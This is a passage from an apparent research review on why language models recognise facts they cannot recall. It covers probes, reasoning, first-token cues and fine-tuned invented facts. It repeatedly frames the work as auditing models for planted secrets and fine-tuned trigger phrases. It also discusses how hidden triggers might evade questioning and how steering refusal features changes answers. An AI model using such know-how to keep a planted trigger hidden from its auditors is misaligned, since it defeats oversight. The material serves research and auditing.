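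When the options include Love and Money, Friends Again and Deacon Blue, a model can choose correctly without a stored link from Paterson to the band. It can instead connect each band with its bassist, which is the direction in which the article presents the fact. The encoding tasks don't rule this out, because Paterson is the answer in all of them. Some of the reverse failures may therefore involve a link that the model never stored. The result is still useful to an auditor, because it shows that a model can pick out a name that it fails to produce.

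Unlike a verification question, a multiple-choice question makes the model choose one of four options, so the score doesn't show whether the model would say yes to the right answer presented alone, or how many wrong answers it would also accept. Calderon and colleagues put the right answer in each position equally often, so a preference for one position can't raise the score. But a model that can rule out two wrong options still has an even chance of guessing right.

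### What reasoning recovers

Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap between the two question types from 9 points to 2. With reasoning, the models trained to reason recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

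These results are the study's best evidence that the gap is not just a product of the definitions, because the test uses the same four questions with and without reasoning. If GPT-5 can answer all four after reasoning, its failure without reasoning did not mean that it lacked the information.

With reasoning, the models trained to reason gave right answers more consistently. That wouldn't happen if reasoning helped only by making answers more varied, so that a right one turned up by luck. The three larger Gemma models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, did fit that explanation. They became more likely to give a right answer at least once in eight tries, but less likely to give it consistently.

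A model might also work out the answer from other facts. It could connect Oasis with the Boardwalk because the band came from Manchester and the Boardwalk was a club there where new bands played. Calderon and colleagues think recall is the simpler explanation, since each question concerns a single fact and reasoning recovered less than 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. They accept that this evidence does not rule out inference. The recovery rate is also weak evidence for the best models. Gemini-3-Pro had failed to encode only about 40 facts, and these may well be obscure ones that it had little other knowledge to infer from.

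### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman and colleagues avoid judging a model by the answers it happens to produce. They collect right and wrong answers to a question, give each a score, and compare every right answer with every wrong one. The model's knowledge of the fact, *K*, is the share of these pairs in which the right answer has the higher score:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

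An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens in its output, while an internal score can also use the model's activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external score.

The researchers used three external scores. The first is the probability that the model produces the answer when asked the question, and the second adjusts that probability for the answer's length. For the third, called P(True), they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and measured the probability of the reply "correct". P(True) was the best external score in every test. They also tried having the model rate answers with a number, but this worked poorly. Their internal score came from a probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

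They show how this works with the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of producing it | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
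| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. P(True) scores "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and the same as "BMW Group", a tie that the definition counts as a failure. It scores "Volvo" above two wrong answers, so *K* is 5/8. The probe scores both right answers above all four wrong ones.

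A method can rank answers well and still misjudge them individually. If an auditor asked the model about each answer separately, the P(True) scores suggest that it would say yes to both Volvo answers and to "BMW" and "BMW Group". If the probe accepted only answers that scored above 0.5, it would reject all six.

### Answers that never came up

The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, the researchers collected one answer that the model generated by always picking the most likely token, plus 1,000 sampled answers. They added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where it had not come up.

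On average, the probe's *K* was 40% higher than that of the best external score, a relative difference equivalent to going from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. Llama's gap was small largely because its P(True) scores ranked answers well. A study that used only the probability of producing an answer would have found much more hidden knowledge in Llama, although an auditor could have found a good part of it by asking the model whether answers were true.

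The models answered 21% of the questions correctly when they always picked the most likely token. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 24%. If the sampled answers had always included the right one, the probe would have picked it for 32% of the questions.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. In about one in eight of these cases (7% of all questions), the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model gave that answer a probability below 1%. The model might still produce some of these answers if sampled more, since an answer with a probability of one in a thousand fails to appear in 1,000 samples about 37% of the time. But an auditor who asks a question ten or twenty times would probably not see them.

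Conversely, finding a right answer somewhere in 1,000 samples does not show that the model had encoded it, because it may have been a lucky guess. A right answer came up at least once for 44% of the questions, but the probe chose correctly from the samples for only 24%.

### What a trained probe can show

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its success could come from its training as well as from the model. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 questions whose facts did not overlap with those in the test questions, so it couldn't have memorized who made the Volvo B58. They also chose training questions that the model had answered correctly and paired each right answer with a wrong one, because otherwise the probe might have learned to recognize questions that are easy for the model.

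Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, show why that precaution matters. They trained probes to predict, from a model's activations while it reads a question, whether it will answer correctly. Probes trained on a different model's activations did about as well, because the models found mostly the same questions hard. On factual questions that only one of the two models got right, probes trained on the model's own activations did better, but only by about 5%. *K* avoids this problem because it compares answers to the same question, so difficulty doesn't vary between them.

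A probe can also pick up information that is already available in the model's output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe gave a valid conclusion a higher score than an invalid one 96% of the time. The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" ranked them correctly 89% of the time, but this never showed in its answers because the model was so biased towards "yes". Correcting for this bias with a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe had almost no advantage (99% against 98%).

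A constant lean towards yes doesn't explain the 40% gap in *Inside-Out*, because it doesn't change the order in which P(True) ranks the answers. Another result from Villuri and colleagues is more of a problem. In the more usual kind of study, where the model writes its own answers and a probe predicts which are right, ten simple features of the answer's text did at least as well as the probe.

The probe in *Inside-Out* may have had similar help. The right answers in its training data exactly matched entries in the dataset, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual output more likely. The probe could have partly learned what a dataset entry looks like. The right answers that the researchers added to the lists also came from the dataset, so learning this would have raised their scores. Testing a classifier given only the text would show how much of the gap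 this explains. The comparison was also uneven, since the probe was trained on 2,000 questions and P(True) had only a prompt. A better prompt or some training for P(True) might close part of the gap.

Even without these problems, a probe may detect information the model does not use. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two kinds of probe, one trained to find the right option and the other to predict the option the model chooses. The first was right more often than the models were, and the second often predicted their choices with more than 90% accuracy. Information about the right answer was therefore present even when the model chose a different one.

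### What the two studies establish about encyclopedic facts

Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may consist of facts that a model would state in the right context. Neither team applied the other's test to its own facts, so this remains open. For example, nobody knows whether Gemma-2-9B would name Volvo if it had to complete an article about the B58. The two tests can also disagree, because the article-completion test can miss a fact if the tester doesn't supply a helpful context. An auditor looking for a planted secret may be unable to use either test, because article completion requires something like the original training text and the other test requires access to the activations.

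Together, the studies show that a wrong answer to an open question is weak evidence that a model has not encoded an encyclopedic fact. Calderon and colleagues support this with large commercial models and without using activations, and their results with reasoning do not depend on the uneven definitions. *Inside-Out* provides weaker evidence because it relies on a probe, but it also indicates that asking many more times may not help. The studies do not give one figure for how common the problem is. Without reasoning, GPT-5 fails to recall 35% or 17% of the facts it has encoded, depending on whether the reverse questions count. Both studies use facts that were probably in the models' ordinary training text, and the figures could be very different for a behaviour added by fine-tuning.

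Neither study measures the rate of unsupported yeses, because neither recorded when a model answered yes. Calderon and colleagues used no yes/no questions. Gekhman and colleagues asked the model whether each answer was correct, but they used the probabilities to rank answers, not to count yeses. Their data could give a rate for verification questions. The Volvo B58 would probably count as an unsupported yes, since the model would accept "Volvo" but would most likely answer "BMW" to the open question. But it would also accept "BMW", so its yes to "Volvo" would be little evidence of what it had encoded. Neither study included existence questions, such as whether the model knows who makes the B58.

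## Why do recognition and recall come apart?

Both studies of encyclopedic facts tested finished models and did not trace how often each fact had appeared in training. They could show that a model failed to state a fact it had encoded, but not how this came about. Davidson and colleagues controlled the training by teaching models invented facts. They questioned the models after every round, so they could see when a model began to confirm a fact and when it began to state it.

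### Teaching models invented facts

Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2). The training data covered 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas, including medicine, politics and religion. One fact was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models trained only on ten differently worded sentences for each fact, never on questions about them. The researchers prompted the models to reason before answering.

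Verification improved first in all eight models. For part of training, a model answered verification questions about Hoibalbali well above chance but almost never named the drug when asked for the cure. More training usually closed this gap, and did so faster in larger models, although Phi-4 Mini still had a gap at the end. The gap was not visible in the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the training text and could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed.

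A bias towards answering yes cannot explain the early success, because Davidson and colleagues also asked each question in reversed form, so a model that always replied "True" would be right only half the time. A more serious weakness is that the false pairs they describe are easy to reject. They joined an invented name to a real one, as in the question of whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, because a pair of invented names has no clear truth value. A model can reject that pair just from what it knows about malaria. Some of the early success may come from a vague association between unfamiliar names, so a stricter test would pair an invented disease with a drug that cures a different invented disease in the training sentences.

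Davidson and colleagues explain the order by saying that a model needs less exposure to a fact to confirm it than to state it. Suppose training raises the probability of the first token of the drug's name from one in a million to one in a thousand. A yes/no answer could reflect that thousandfold increase, but when asked the open question, the model will still almost always start with some other token. On this account, a detectable preference for the right name is enough for recognition, but recall requires the name to be more likely than any alternative.

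These models learned the facts through fine-tuning on short sentences that stated nothing else. Davidson and colleagues expect ordinary text to produce larger gaps, but they did not test this. Facts learned this way are more like the planted secrets an auditor looks for than Wikipedia facts are, because people who plant secrets usually use fine-tuning too.

### What later training does to a fact

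In the second phase, Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models quickly lost the ability to state the invented facts. Their accuracy at verifying those facts fell more slowly and then levelled off.

Accuracy on the verification questions levelled off at a higher level for larger models and for models that had trained longer on the invented facts before the switch. Levelling off alone could be the result of guessing, since a model that has forgotten everything still gets half of the questions right, but guessing would not produce either difference. So a model can confirm a fact it cannot state either because the fact appeared too rarely in its training or because later training removed its ability to state it.

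In the third phase, Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned the original answers, rewrote all the training sentences with new answers, and trained the models on those sentences alone. The models soon gave the new answer to open questions and almost never the old one. When asked to verify an answer, however, they still accepted the old one as well as the new one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that no training sentence denied the old answer. Similarly, journalists reporting that a company has a new director rarely add that the previous one no longer holds the post.

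A third answer that the models had never seen for that disease would have been a useful control. If they had accepted it too, their yes to the old answer would have shown only that they readily accept invented names. The Billboard test described earlier comes closer to having such a control. The odds that GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash would correctly reject a song from a nearby week were about 40% lower than for a random song from the top ten. GPT 5.4 was worst with songs from the week before, while Gemini did about equally badly with songs from earlier and later weeks.

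This differs slightly from an outdated fact. It remains true that last week's number three was third last week, so the model may be mixing up two true facts. The song is also probably still near third place, which makes the false claim almost right. The invented facts are better evidence that an old answer can survive, and the chart example shows that large commercial models make a related error.

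Someone who corrects a model and then checks the correction with open questions will see only the new answer. If the model says yes when asked whether the old answer is correct, that can reveal what it learned earlier, but it doesn't predict what the model will now state.

### The same order in commercial models

Outsiders cannot control how often a fact appears in the training data of GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3, so Davidson and colleagues used how widely a fact is published as a proxy. Newspapers and websites report the closing value of the S&P 500 widely, basketball scores less widely, and winning lottery numbers hardly at all. The questions covered 2002 to 2024, and recent events also have more online coverage than those from the early 2000s.

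For events with the least coverage, the models could neither state nor confirm the answer. With more coverage they could confirm it but often not state it, and with the most coverage they could do both. The models reached this last stage for share prices from earlier dates than for basketball scores, and they did not fully reach it for lottery numbers from any year. Basketball scores from around 2013 belong to the middle stage, since GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of the true scores but could state only half.

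Two features of the test probably widen the gap between recognition and recall. A model with only approximate knowledge of the share index can reject many false values without being able to give the figure, as with the basketball scores. The test also counts refusals as failures to state an answer. The smaller models GPT 5.4 mini and nano produced almost no lottery numbers, mostly because they refused. The invented facts avoid the problem of approximate knowledge, since a model either names Hoibalbali or does not.

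An earlier study by Yuda Song and colleagues found no gap when Qwen-2 models answered questions that people had typed into Google. Davidson and colleagues suggest that such facts are common enough for a model to both confirm and state them. That fits their account, but an independent count of how often the training data contained each fact would strengthen it. Without one, they could explain either result by assuming that the model had seen the facts often enough or too rarely.

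### Smaller models and the tendency to affirm

Developers often make a small model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one. Davidson and colleagues compared three sizes of each commercial family, and also raised the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes to itself before it answers, from low to medium. These are averages over share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, with the low setting before the arrow and the medium setting after it:

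| Model | States the answer | Accepts true statements | Accepts false statements | Bias towards yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% → 45% | 82% → 90% | 36% → 39% | 0.18 → 0.29 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% → 31% | 71% → 91% | 46% → 57% | 0.18 → 0.49 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% → 0% | 49% → 69% | 71% → 83% | 0.20 → 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% → 64% | 82% → 86% | 17% → 16% | −0.01 → 0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% → 62% | 89% → 90% | 25% → 23% | 0.14 → 0.13 |
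| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 35% → 35% | 78% → 63% | 44% → 37% | 0.22 → 0.00 |

The bias is *t* + *f* − 1, the same quantity that Hasan, Greff and Grissom used for logic questions. In the Gemini family, it grows as the models get smaller. Flash accepts more true statements and more false ones than Pro. According to signal detection theory, the two models distinguish true from false equally well (*d′* is about 1.9 for both), but Flash has a lower threshold for answering yes.

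Davidson and colleagues also conclude that distillation widens the gap between verification and generation, but their measure makes this hard to judge. It subtracts the share of answers a model can state from its accuracy on verification questions. A model that has learned none of the facts gets 0% on open questions but 50% on verification questions by guessing, so the gap tends to grow as knowledge disappears. GPT 5.4 nano has the widest gap of the six, 39 points, yet it accepts false statements more often than true ones.

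The correction for guessing used earlier, (*t* − *f*) / (1 − *f*), gives a fairer comparison. At low effort, GPT 5.4 recognizes about 27 percentage points more than it can state, while GPT 5.4 mini recognizes only about 16 points more. In the Gemini family, this gap rises from about 13 points for Pro to 23 for Flash and 25 for Flash Lite. The conclusion therefore holds for Gemini but not for GPT.

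More reasoning hardly changed what any of the models could state. It made the GPT models, especially the two smaller ones, say yes more often to both true and false statements. For GPT 5.4, part of the change was a better ability to distinguish true from false, with *d′* rising from about 1.3 to 1.6. Flash Lite, by contrast, lost its bias but also some of that ability. An auditor who changes the reasoning effort setting between tests would have to measure *t* and *f* again.

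### The start of the answer

The training experiments show when a model loses or lacks the ability to state a fact, but not where in the answer it goes wrong. Sok and colleagues looked for that point using *first-token cueing*, the test described earlier, in which supplying the correct first token fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors made by 16 open models.

Supplying the right first token corrected between 40% and 50% of errors for every model except the three weakest, and this share did not fall with model size. Llama-3.1 70B, for instance, got 3,058 of 12,253 questions wrong. The right first token corrected 47% of these errors, while making only 4% of the model's right answers wrong. Supplying more of the answer added much less. For Llama-3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer openings together.

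The model's ranking of tokens predicted which errors the cue would correct. The cue corrected about two-thirds of the errors when the right token had ranked second to fifth, but fewer than a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. This is roughly what we would expect from the made-up example about Hoibalbali. In many errors the right name ranks close behind the one the model gives, and in others it ranks far lower but the model can still produce it when given its beginning.

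Sok and colleagues then checked whether the models could reach the same answers without the cue. They had Llama-3.1 8B reason about each question 16 times and counted a success if any answer was right. This corrected 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. By subtraction, it corrected only about 43% of the errors that the cue had not. Repeated reasoning and the cue therefore tend to recover the same facts, though either can also succeed through lucky guesses.

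### Separating recognition from a hint

A first token is also a clue, like the "P" that could lead a model to guess Paris for the 1900 Olympics. Results in other languages suggest that more informative clues help more. The first token helped in all seven languages tested, but least in Arabic and Russian. Sok and colleagues think this is because the first token of a Russian answer is often a single letter, which gives little information about the rest.

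Their *crossed-cue control* separates the two effects. Some first tokens have an almost automatic ending. After "Leon", for example, a model will tend to write "ardo" with confidence whatever the question was. To cancel such effects, they paired questions whose answers were of the same type, such as two cities, and gave each question both the first token of its own answer and that of its partner's, so that each token was right for one question and wrong for the other.

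They used only questions where the right start was not among the model's most likely first tokens, which together held 95% of the probability. They also matched the two starts so that the model had given them about equal probability. If a cue works only as a hint, the model should continue "L" for London as confidently as "P" for Paris. Confidence here means low uncertainty about the next tokens.

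| Model | Answer changed after the right start | Answer changed after the wrong start | More confident after the right start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 74% | 78% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 60% | 63% | 65% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 83% | 89% | 64% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 80% | 83% | 60% |

The models abandoned their original answer about as readily for a wrong start as for a right one, so giving up an answer under pressure doesn't show that the new answer is better. But they continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60–67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if the start acted only as a hint. Sok and colleagues interpret this as the models recognizing a start they had not considered.

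The effect is real but modest. If a model always favours the correct start when it recognizes it and otherwise favours one of the two at random, a rate of 67% means that it recognized the start in about a third of the questions, and a rate of 60% means a fifth. These fractions may include cases of partial knowledge. A question about a French painter makes a French-sounding name more likely, so a model could favour the correct start without having stored the fact. For Llama-3.1 8B, the preference also held when the researchers matched the answers by finer types, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

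### Why models rarely find the right start unaided

If a model continues a right start more confidently than a wrong one, it might find the right start by trying many and keeping the one that leads to its most confident answer. Sok and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1 8B, beginning its answers to each question with 36 different first characters. For two-thirds of the questions, at least one of the answers was right. But when they used the model's own scores to choose among the answers, accuracy improved only about as much as with beam search, a standard method that keeps several likely partial answers instead of one.

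The obstacle was the model's original mistake. The model usually continued the right start more confidently than most of the alternatives, but less confidently than the wrong start it had first preferred. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that the Stone Roses played first at the Boardwalk will complete that name with high confidence. A preference that favors the right answer in only two out of three comparisons with one alternative is also far too weak to pick it out from 35 alternatives.

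This explains how a model can store an answer, recognize it to some extent when someone offers it, and still fail to recall it. Sok and colleagues conclude that choosing between starts will need evidence from outside the model, such as a document search. In their experiments, that evidence was the answer key. The share of errors that the cue corrected therefore measures how many missed answers the model could produce with help from the key. It doesn't predict how many an auditor without the key would recover.

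### Is the name weaker when naming fails?

The experiments so far leave open whether the name is fully present inside the model but blocked at the last step, or only faintly present. Cárdenas Piepereit looked at this in three small models, Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini. He gave them descriptions of 200 everyday objects and asked for each object's name. For 65, 33 and 39 of the objects respectively, the model failed to name the object but could still match its name to the right description among four.

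He then found that, in the middle layers of all three models, the activations after the description were much closer to those after the right name than to those after ten other names of similar familiarity. To test whether this information had any effect, he copied the activations from the description into a prompt whose description was the word "thing" repeated. This made the right name far more likely than copying in activations from descriptions of other objects.

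Cárdenas Piepereit matched objects that the model could not name with objects that it could. The two groups did not differ significantly in their closeness to the right name. But copying the activations raised the name's probability by a factor 5 to 12 times smaller for the objects the model had failed to name. He describes this as reduced but not absent name information. This result is more consistent with a preference too weak to determine the output than with a complete name that is blocked just before output.

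The evidence is thin, with only 15, 30 and 34 matched pairs. Copying the activations for a whole description may also give the second prompt the description itself, from which the model can work out the name afresh. Copying only the activations at the last token, halfway through the network, had almost no effect. A further test measured whether the model represented a description and its paraphrase less consistently when naming failed. It suggested a deficit in SmolLM2 that later checks did not support, suggested none in Phi-3-mini and was inconclusive for Qwen2. All three models are also far smaller than those auditors usually question.

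### How reasoning restores access

Reasoning is the only method that has brought out missing answers without anyone supplying part of them. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on *Inside-Out*, studied why it works in *Thinking to Recall*. They used three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. They asked 2,000 factual questions and sampled up to 100 answers to each.

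With reasoning on, the models were more likely to answer a question correctly at least once, however many answers the researchers sampled. On one of the two question sets, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3-32B got right at least once at some sample sizes. The improvement does not seem to come mainly from working through several steps. About nine in ten questions in that set needed only one fact, and the more complex questions did not benefit more, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

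Part of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On the harder question set, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. With its own reasoning, the model's expected accuracy was 27.9%, so the repeated sentence accounted for about three-quarters of the gain. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered as well as the switch to reasoning mode. On this question set, the benefit grew with length up to about 2,000 tokens, then shrank.

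The content of the reasoning also mattered, mainly for answers that came up rarely. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the same model with reasoning switched off. The list restored most of the benefit of reasoning over many attempts, and much more than filler of the same length did. They call this effect *factual priming*, after the way one idea makes related ideas easier for people to recall.

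Their example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. The model named the wrong king when it answered without reasoning. It correctly named Birendra when its context contained a list of the other kings, but named the seventh king when the list was replaced with filler of the same length. This is not pure recall, because completing an ordered list takes a small inference. But it shows how a model can build a context that makes the right name likely to come next, much as the Wikipedia article did in the encoding tests.

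A model can also prime itself with errors. When all the checkable facts in the reasoning were true, the final answer was right 41% of the time on the harder set, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Much of this difference arises because hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question. A confident answer after a long chain of reasoning may therefore depend on something the model made up along the way.

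### Why more reasoning did not help with basketball scores

These results seem to conflict with those for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. In Calderon and colleagues' WikiProfile tests, reasoning helped models recall 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, more reasoning changed the share of stated answers by at most one percentage point in each of the six models.

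The results may differ mostly because the studies made different comparisons. Calderon and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues switched reasoning from off to on, whereas Davidson and colleagues raised it from low to medium. A model at the low setting can already reason a little. If that small amount brings most of the benefit, which is plausible given the limits on filler text, more reasoning would add little. The result for basketball scores therefore shows that a model that is already reasoning gains nothing from somewhat more of it, not that reasoning has no effect on recall.

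The kind of fact probably matters too. Someone trying to recall the bassist of Love and Money can think of the band's other members, its record label and its origins in Friends Again, any of which may lead to the name. Very little leads to the exact score of a basketball game. Remembering who won and who played well narrows the possibilities but does not settle whether the losing team had 96 points or 97. Lottery numbers have no related facts that could help someone recall them.

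The experiments with invented facts support this second explanation. The models reasoned before every answer, but the gap between recognition and recall still appeared. Nothing else in their training mentioned Hoibalbali, so they had no related facts to prime themselves with. However, these models were fairly small, and several had no special training in reasoning. In the WikiProfile tests, models of that kind also gained less consistency from reasoning.

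Averaging may also hide a small effect. The models did well on share prices and badly on lottery numbers, so basketball scores had the most room for improvement. If recall of basketball scores had risen by three points and nothing else had changed, the average would have risen by only one point.

Models may also spend extra effort on the wrong kind of reasoning. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, point out that developers train reasoning mostly on tasks such as mathematics and programming. They tested four reasoning models on trivia and web-search questions and found that, by default, the models did not reason about them as well as they could. Telling the models to think step by step helped, though they don't need this instruction for mathematics. Further training on factual questions also helped. A higher effort setting might therefore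 produce more checking and calculation without more of the related facts that aid recall.

The explanation about isolated facts matters most for audits. A trigger phrase planted by fine-tuning is more like the Hoibalbali example than the Scottish bassist one, because little else in the model's training is related to it. Reasoning might therefore fail to help the model state the phrase, even if the model has encoded it and would confirm it when asked. Researchers could test this by teaching models some invented facts in isolation and others alongside related invented facts, then asking about both kinds with reasoning off and on.

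## When a model says it knows an answer, can it give it?

An auditor who has no candidate answer for a model to confirm can only ask whether the model knows the answer. A "yes" is reliable only if the model can predict how well it would do on a question it has not yet answered.

### Training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict the probability that they know the answer to a question, which they called P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from a model and counted the right ones. If 20 were right, the training data listed the question 20 times as known and 10 times as unknown. They then added a small output that gives the probability as a number, and fine-tuned it together with the model. They also considered having the model state a percentage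 in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments. P(IK) is therefore closer to a probe's score than to a written "yes" from the model.

On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated: when the score was around 70%, the model got about 70% of the questions right. P(IK) did worse on other kinds of question. The table shows how often the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave a higher score to a question it could usually answer than to one it usually couldn't. Random scores would do this 50% of the time.

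| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86% | 87% |
| Arithmetic | 93% | 99% |
| Finishing a story passage | 61% | 85% |
| Writing Python functions | 69% | 88% |
| Maths word problems | 62% | 75% |

Even where the probabilities were in the right order, they could be badly off. After training on trivia alone, the average squared error for arithmetic was 0.19, not much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The probabilities were mostly too low, and on the story passages they were low for nearly everything. Training on four tasks improved the probabilities for those tasks but made them too high on the word problems, which were not among the four.

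One likely reason is that the model learned which trivia questions are hard, which is little help in predicting whether it can fill in a missing word in a story. To test how much the score depended on the particular model, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text. Model A's score averaged 46% on questions that only A got right and 41% on questions that only model B got right. B's score averaged 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on the questions only A got right. So only about six points reflected what the particular model could answer, which fits the small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues later found for probes trained on a model's own activations.

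P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows an answer, responds to more than a question's difficulty. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. But its training target was the share of the model's answers that were right, so a fact that the model had encoded but never produced counted as unknown. Even a perfectly accurate P(IK) would therefore predict only how reliably the model recalls an answer.

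Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested the extent of models' knowledge without asking the models about it. They fine-tuned small, older models on invented diaries, with one to eight separate entries per diarist, then asked for all of one diarist's entries in order. Given enough parameters and training data, the models produced the right number of entries, while smaller ones stopped at a seemingly random point. Prato and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger models know how much they know. A simpler reading is that a model stops after a diarist's last entry because nothing followed that entry in training. The researchers did not ask the models to predict beforehand how many entries they could give.

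More recent tests find large differences between models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* scores 14 models from 0 to 1 on 3,000 questions that they should mostly be unable to answer. The score combines declining to answer, avoiding unhedged false claims and giving realistic confidence ratings. Scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all the models could find an answer when a document contained it. Models that declined more often did not reliably give more realistic confidence ratings, though 14 models are too few to settle that. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model which often says "I don't know" is more reliable when it says it does know. GPT-5's mostly correct "guesses" about the US economy show that a model's denials of knowledge can be just as misleading.

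### How a familiar name can produce a yes

A model could claim to know an answer it can't give if it recognizes a name by one process and retrieves facts about it by another. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signs of this separation in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, most of them inactive for any given text. They called a basketball player, film, city or song "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong.

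Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. The same features did this for all four types. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

To find out whether these features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the activations while the model processed a question. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player the model had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

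The added features were about twice as large as the activations, so these results may exaggerate what happens in normal use. Ferrando and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by altering the model's weights so that it could no longer represent the unknown-name feature. Refusals fell sharply, so the model seems to rely on the feature when it refuses.

However, recognition and retrieval are partly linked. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and some carry facts from a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even when the name was known, so the feature can hinder recall as well as trigger a refusal.

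*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. It reports that the model declines to answer by default, and that features for known names suppress the refusal. A model might then answer a question about a musician's birthplace because it recognizes the musician, even if it can't retrieve the birthplace. The suppression also doesn't depend on having the fact right. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that Gemma 2 2B, asked in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that steering worked on this wrong belief too.

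This evidence explains refusals better than it explains answers to existence questions. Ferrando and colleagues also asked, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", with many names. The 2-billion-parameter model favoured yes even for unknown names. Strengthening the features shifted its preference only slightly in the expected direction. A general bias towards answering yes may therefore explain more of these answers than familiarity does.

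The study also left out names for which the model gave only one correct fact. These cases matter most here, because the model may recognize the name but lack the fact in question. When a model says it knows a fact but can't state it, it may have failed to recall the fact or may never have had it. Recognizing the name is equally compatible with both, so finding the known-name feature active would not tell an auditor which explanation is correct.

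### Asking about things that do not exist

When a model says yes about an invented concept, it is either making an empty claim or showing an answering bias. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 60,000 such concepts by recombining parts of real ones. Examples include the term "pericline circuit" and the named entity "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival." They kept only concepts with no exact match in a text collection of more than two trillion tokens. They then asked models whether each concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. Another model judged whether each reply declined the question, and saying that the concept does not exist counted as declining.

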